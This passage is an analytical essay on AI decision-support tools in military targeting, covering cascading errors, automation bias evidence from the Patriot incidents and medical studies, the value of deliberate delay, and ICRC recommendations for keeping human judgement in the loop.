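Geairon thinks such tools raise the diligence that the law expects, because a commander who has seen the forecast can't later call the harm unforeseeable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns instead that protection will decline as states accept probabilities in place of legal assessment. Both could happen at once, with armies taking more care over the harms a model displays and less over those it omits. Geairon acknowledges that these omissions could be serious, since datasets often miss improvised repairs and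 informal aid routes.

By Hinds's test, the substation model has a clear goal and probably has good data at the start of a war, but the data will be much worse after months of bombing and makeshift wiring. Then, as with the no-strike list, a forecast that hospitals will lose water is a reason to hold back, but a forecast of little harm is weak evidence that an attack is safe.

A supporter could reply that the commander's only alternative is a guess, and that even a flawed model may be better than a guess. Hinds's suitability test doesn't include that comparison, but Davidovic's does, at least for military results, because it would permit AI only where AI significantly outperforms decisions made without it. Hinds can accept much of the reply, since she allows commanders to use AI as one source among several, but she gives them no way to judge how much better than a guess a model has to be.

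The US military evidently thinks AI can be part of the remedy. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after the Minab strike, for which the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. By Hinds's reasoning, this could protect civilians if the software compares a proposed target with recent images or a different kind of source, but it would add little if the software only rechecked the same old records.

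## What does human judgement need when a machine gives the advice?

Checking a program's output protects civilians only if the officer checking it is able and willing to disagree with it. Hinds discusses this problem most fully in "Algorithms of war", her October 2023 post with Ruben Stewart. Stewart and Hinds argue that because decision-support systems influence decisions without making them, the people who decide need advice they can verify and time to think about it, and that AI can make both harder to get.

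### Errors that build on one another

A headquarters may run several programs in sequence, each using the output of the one before. Stewart and Hinds warn that a small fault in the first recommendation can skew the second and those that follow.

Suppose the first program mistakes a bread van behind the bakery for a rocket launcher. A second program, which maps supply networks, relies on that identification and marks the garage where the van is parked overnight as an ammunition store. A third ranks targets by military value and puts the garage near the top. The officer sees a recommendation that looks well supported, but all the support comes from one misread image.

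If each of the three programs were right nine times in ten when given good input, the whole chain would be right only about 73 per cent of the time, unless a later program caught an earlier mistake. Stewart and Hinds say that with enough layers it is almost impossible to verify the final output or find where an error began. An investigator could often do so afterwards if the army had recorded what each program received and produced, but an officer with ten minutes to decide probably could not.

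Their example of unexplained behaviour needs correcting. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 had "drastically, and inexplicably" got worse at a maths problem, falling from 83.6 per cent to 35.2 per cent in three months. The figures come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions 500 questions about "happy numbers". A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Thirteen is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

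Each question was how many happy numbers lay in a short interval, with an instruction to reason step by step. The March version did so in answers averaging more than 2,000 characters, while the June version gave only a final answer. Without the instruction, the two versions did about equally badly, at 27 and 32 per cent, so the missing steps account for most of the drop.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, criticised the first version of the study for testing whether the models could recognise prime numbers using only primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, so a change in the default answer looked like a collapse in ability. Their distinction between what a model can do and what it does with a particular prompt also fits the result of the happy-number test, which they did not discuss.

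GPT-4 is long out of date, and its 2023 score doesn't tell us how current models perform. The episode still matters to armies because an update changed how a model responded to the same instruction. A headquarters that tested a program in March can't assume that the June version will behave the same way.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, may stop an officer from checking the output even when they could. The bias is strongest when time is short. Stewart and Hinds illustrate it with one case from war and one from medicine.

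During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The post quotes a finding by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, that the operators had been trained to trust the system's software. The panel also listed other failures. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and a battery could be almost cut off from other radars and headquarters. The largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen at least once.

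The Patriot did more than advise, because in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, also describes how a human safeguard failed in the second incident. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing. When radar showed what looked like a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired. The missile on the radar was a false track caused by interference, and the interceptor hit the F-18 instead.

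That officer either didn't know or didn't remember what the order would do, so they had not simply deferred to the computer. The case is better evidence that people need to understand a machine than that they trust it too much.

A medical study isolates the bias more cleanly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82 per cent correctly when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

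In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors, Sánchez (2026) cautions against applying these numbers to real clinics. The experiment's AI was simulated, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment still shows that experts can follow bad advice on a task they know well.

### A clinic and a battlefield

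*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a much larger study, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for the usual two radiologists without it. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women who did not have cancer. The software helped radiologists find suspicious areas and sorted the images by whether they needed one radiologist or two.

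The two studies are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice, while the Swedish trial measured the overall effect of using a real product. An AI tool can mislead its users on some images and still help them overall. A military tool might do the same, but the Swedish result is weak evidence that it would.

One reason is the type of task. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a particular spot that the doctor can quickly inspect. Spotting a vehicle in an aerial photograph is similar. But a recommended plan of attack is more like a diagnosis, and checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 doctors and six written cases, the doctors scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent.

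The study might suggest that the doctors should have left the diagnosis to the model, but it is a poor reason to leave military decisions to one. The researchers had a marking scheme, and nobody has one for weighing forty people in a bread queue against a rocket launcher.

War also involves an opponent that, unlike a tumour, disguises itself to defeat a particular program. Stewart and Hinds mention that an enemy could tamper with a targeting system so that it identifies school buses as military vehicles.

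Hospitals can also learn from their mistakes more easily than armies can. The Swedish researchers counted the cancers that were found in the two years after a screening, and a radiologist's suspicion normally leads to more tests before anyone operates. An air strike can't be reversed, and the army that ordered it may never find out who was in the building it hit.

### What extra time is for

Speed is probably the most commonly cited reason for giving commanders AI, since a force that decides faster than its opponent can keep the initiative. Stewart and Hinds reply that a faster tempo often increases the danger to civilians, and that armies already slow down deliberately to reduce that danger, a practice called tactical patience. They argue that extra time lets people see more, understand more and develop more options.

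Their example of seeing more is the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of the city. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces had not had "the luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life, which means watching an area to learn who is there, when they come and go, and where civilians gather.

Such watching takes as long as the people being watched take to go about their day, and a faster computer can't shorten it. An officer who observes the bakery from six o'clock until noon will see the queue form and disperse. Software could search last month's video in minutes, which might help in a settled town. In Kabul that video would have been misleading, because the Taliban had just taken over and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

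Stewart and Hinds don't suggest that AI contributed to the strike. The explanation they quote came from the commander whose forces carried it out. More watching would not have helped if analysts had misread what they saw. The case supports the narrower point that no amount of computing can replace observing what people are doing now.

Understanding takes time too. When staff officers plan an operation themselves, they argue about the ground, the enemy and the civilians, and remember those arguments when something goes wrong. The post quotes Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". An officer who receives a finished plan from a program may know what the plan recommends without knowing which assumptions it depends on.

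With more time, a commander can also move other units into position, issue a warning, or decide not to use force. Civilians can take shelter, stock up on food and water, or leave.

Delay is not right in every case. The military guidance that Stewart and Hinds quote recommends careful planning when time is available and acting sooner would bring no advantage. If the launcher is about to fire on a field hospital, waiting to learn the bakery's opening hours may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

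### Could AI buy time for the final decision?

Some supporters of military AI argue that if software does the slow early work, commanders will have more time for the decision to fire. Stewart and Hinds answer that this risks oversimplifying how armies choose and attack targets, because people need time at every stage to see, understand and find alternatives.

Their answer is convincing for some stages and weak for others. A translator who spends six hours on routine radio messages to find the two that matter learns little from the rest, and software that finds those two in a minute could free most of a day. But if a program compares four ways of destroying the launcher and presents only the best, the staff never have the discussion in which somebody might have mentioned the queue.

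The Swedish trial offers some support for the time-saving argument. According to Sánchez, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, and they still found more cancers. But the hospitals weren't trying to act faster than an opponent. An army that saves an hour on the launcher can use it to watch the yard or prepare the next strike, and if it bought the software to outpace an enemy, it will be tempted to prepare the strike. Commanders would have to order their staff to use the hour for watching. The post doesn't discuss such an order, but the ICRC later recommended something close to it.

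### From workshops to recommendations

The ICRC was studying these problems before the post appeared. It held joint workshops with the Geneva Academy in November 2022, and Anna Greipl of the Academy drafted the report on them, with contributions from Davison and Hinds. The report came out in March 2024. The ICRC later cited it as evidence that automation bias is especially pronounced under pressure. It also drew on the report for 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems, which it sent to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025. The ICRC's event page for the report's launch doesn't record what Hinds said on the panel.

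The ICRC's recommendations address many of the post's criticisms. It says developers should design screens that don't overwhelm users and that let them challenge the output. They should test how people behave with a system as well as how the system performs, and test again after any change to its function, which would cover an update like GPT-4's. Armies should teach users about the system's weaknesses and their own tendency to trust it. After an operation, armies should review how users responded to the output, and they should have a way to suspend a system that causes problems.

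Under another recommendation, an army must not use a decision-support system to generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention. Otherwise a program could choose people and a drone could kill them, with no officer in between.

The ICRC's wording is firmer on legal assessments than on tempo. It says users "must not" rely on AI output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, but only that armed forces "should consider" how to maintain tactical patience, which may involve deliberately slowing down at certain points. That is a mild request, given how much of the 2023 post is about time. These are the institution's recommendations, and *AI in Military Decision Making* (2025), its record of their launch that June, does not list Hinds among the speakers.

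The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain also wants armies and developers to build in legal compliance from the start. According to *Responsible by Design*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the commission would prohibit AI from autonomously selecting and engaging targets. Taken literally, that ban goes further than the ICRC's position, which would still allow some autonomous weapons.

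### Can people be trained to disagree?

Recent medical research gives some reason to doubt these safeguards. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, although the trial cannot show whether it helped because there was no untrained group. Explanations may not be enough either, because a persuasive one can increase trust in an answer without helping the user tell whether it is right.

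Experience seems to offer more protection, though the evidence is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of their ratings, down from 63 per cent without AI. The very experienced readers' rate did not change. In the breast X-ray experiment, however, wrong advice misled even the experts.

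People can also go wrong when a program flags nothing. Sánchez cites a small study of cancers that an AI had missed. Ten British screening readers typically found 71 per cent of them when working alone, but only 39 per cent when working with the AI. An officer using software that marks civilians on a screen might likewise look less carefully for any it has missed.

Hawley is more pessimistic than any of these researchers. He thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the Patriot's automatic mode, but the US Army kept using the mode and reduced its crews' training. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such systems, but in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. The ICRC's demand that armies preserve human judgement could end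 up meaning just as little.

His evidence comes mainly from crews who wait for hours and then have seconds to act. An officer planning tomorrow's strike has a better chance of catching a mistake, so Stewart and Hinds are right to put so much weight on time. An army could measure that chance by planting false recommendations in its exercises and counting how many its officers reject, with and without time pressure. If the officers accept most of them, the army should not use the tool for that task, however accurate the tool is on its own.
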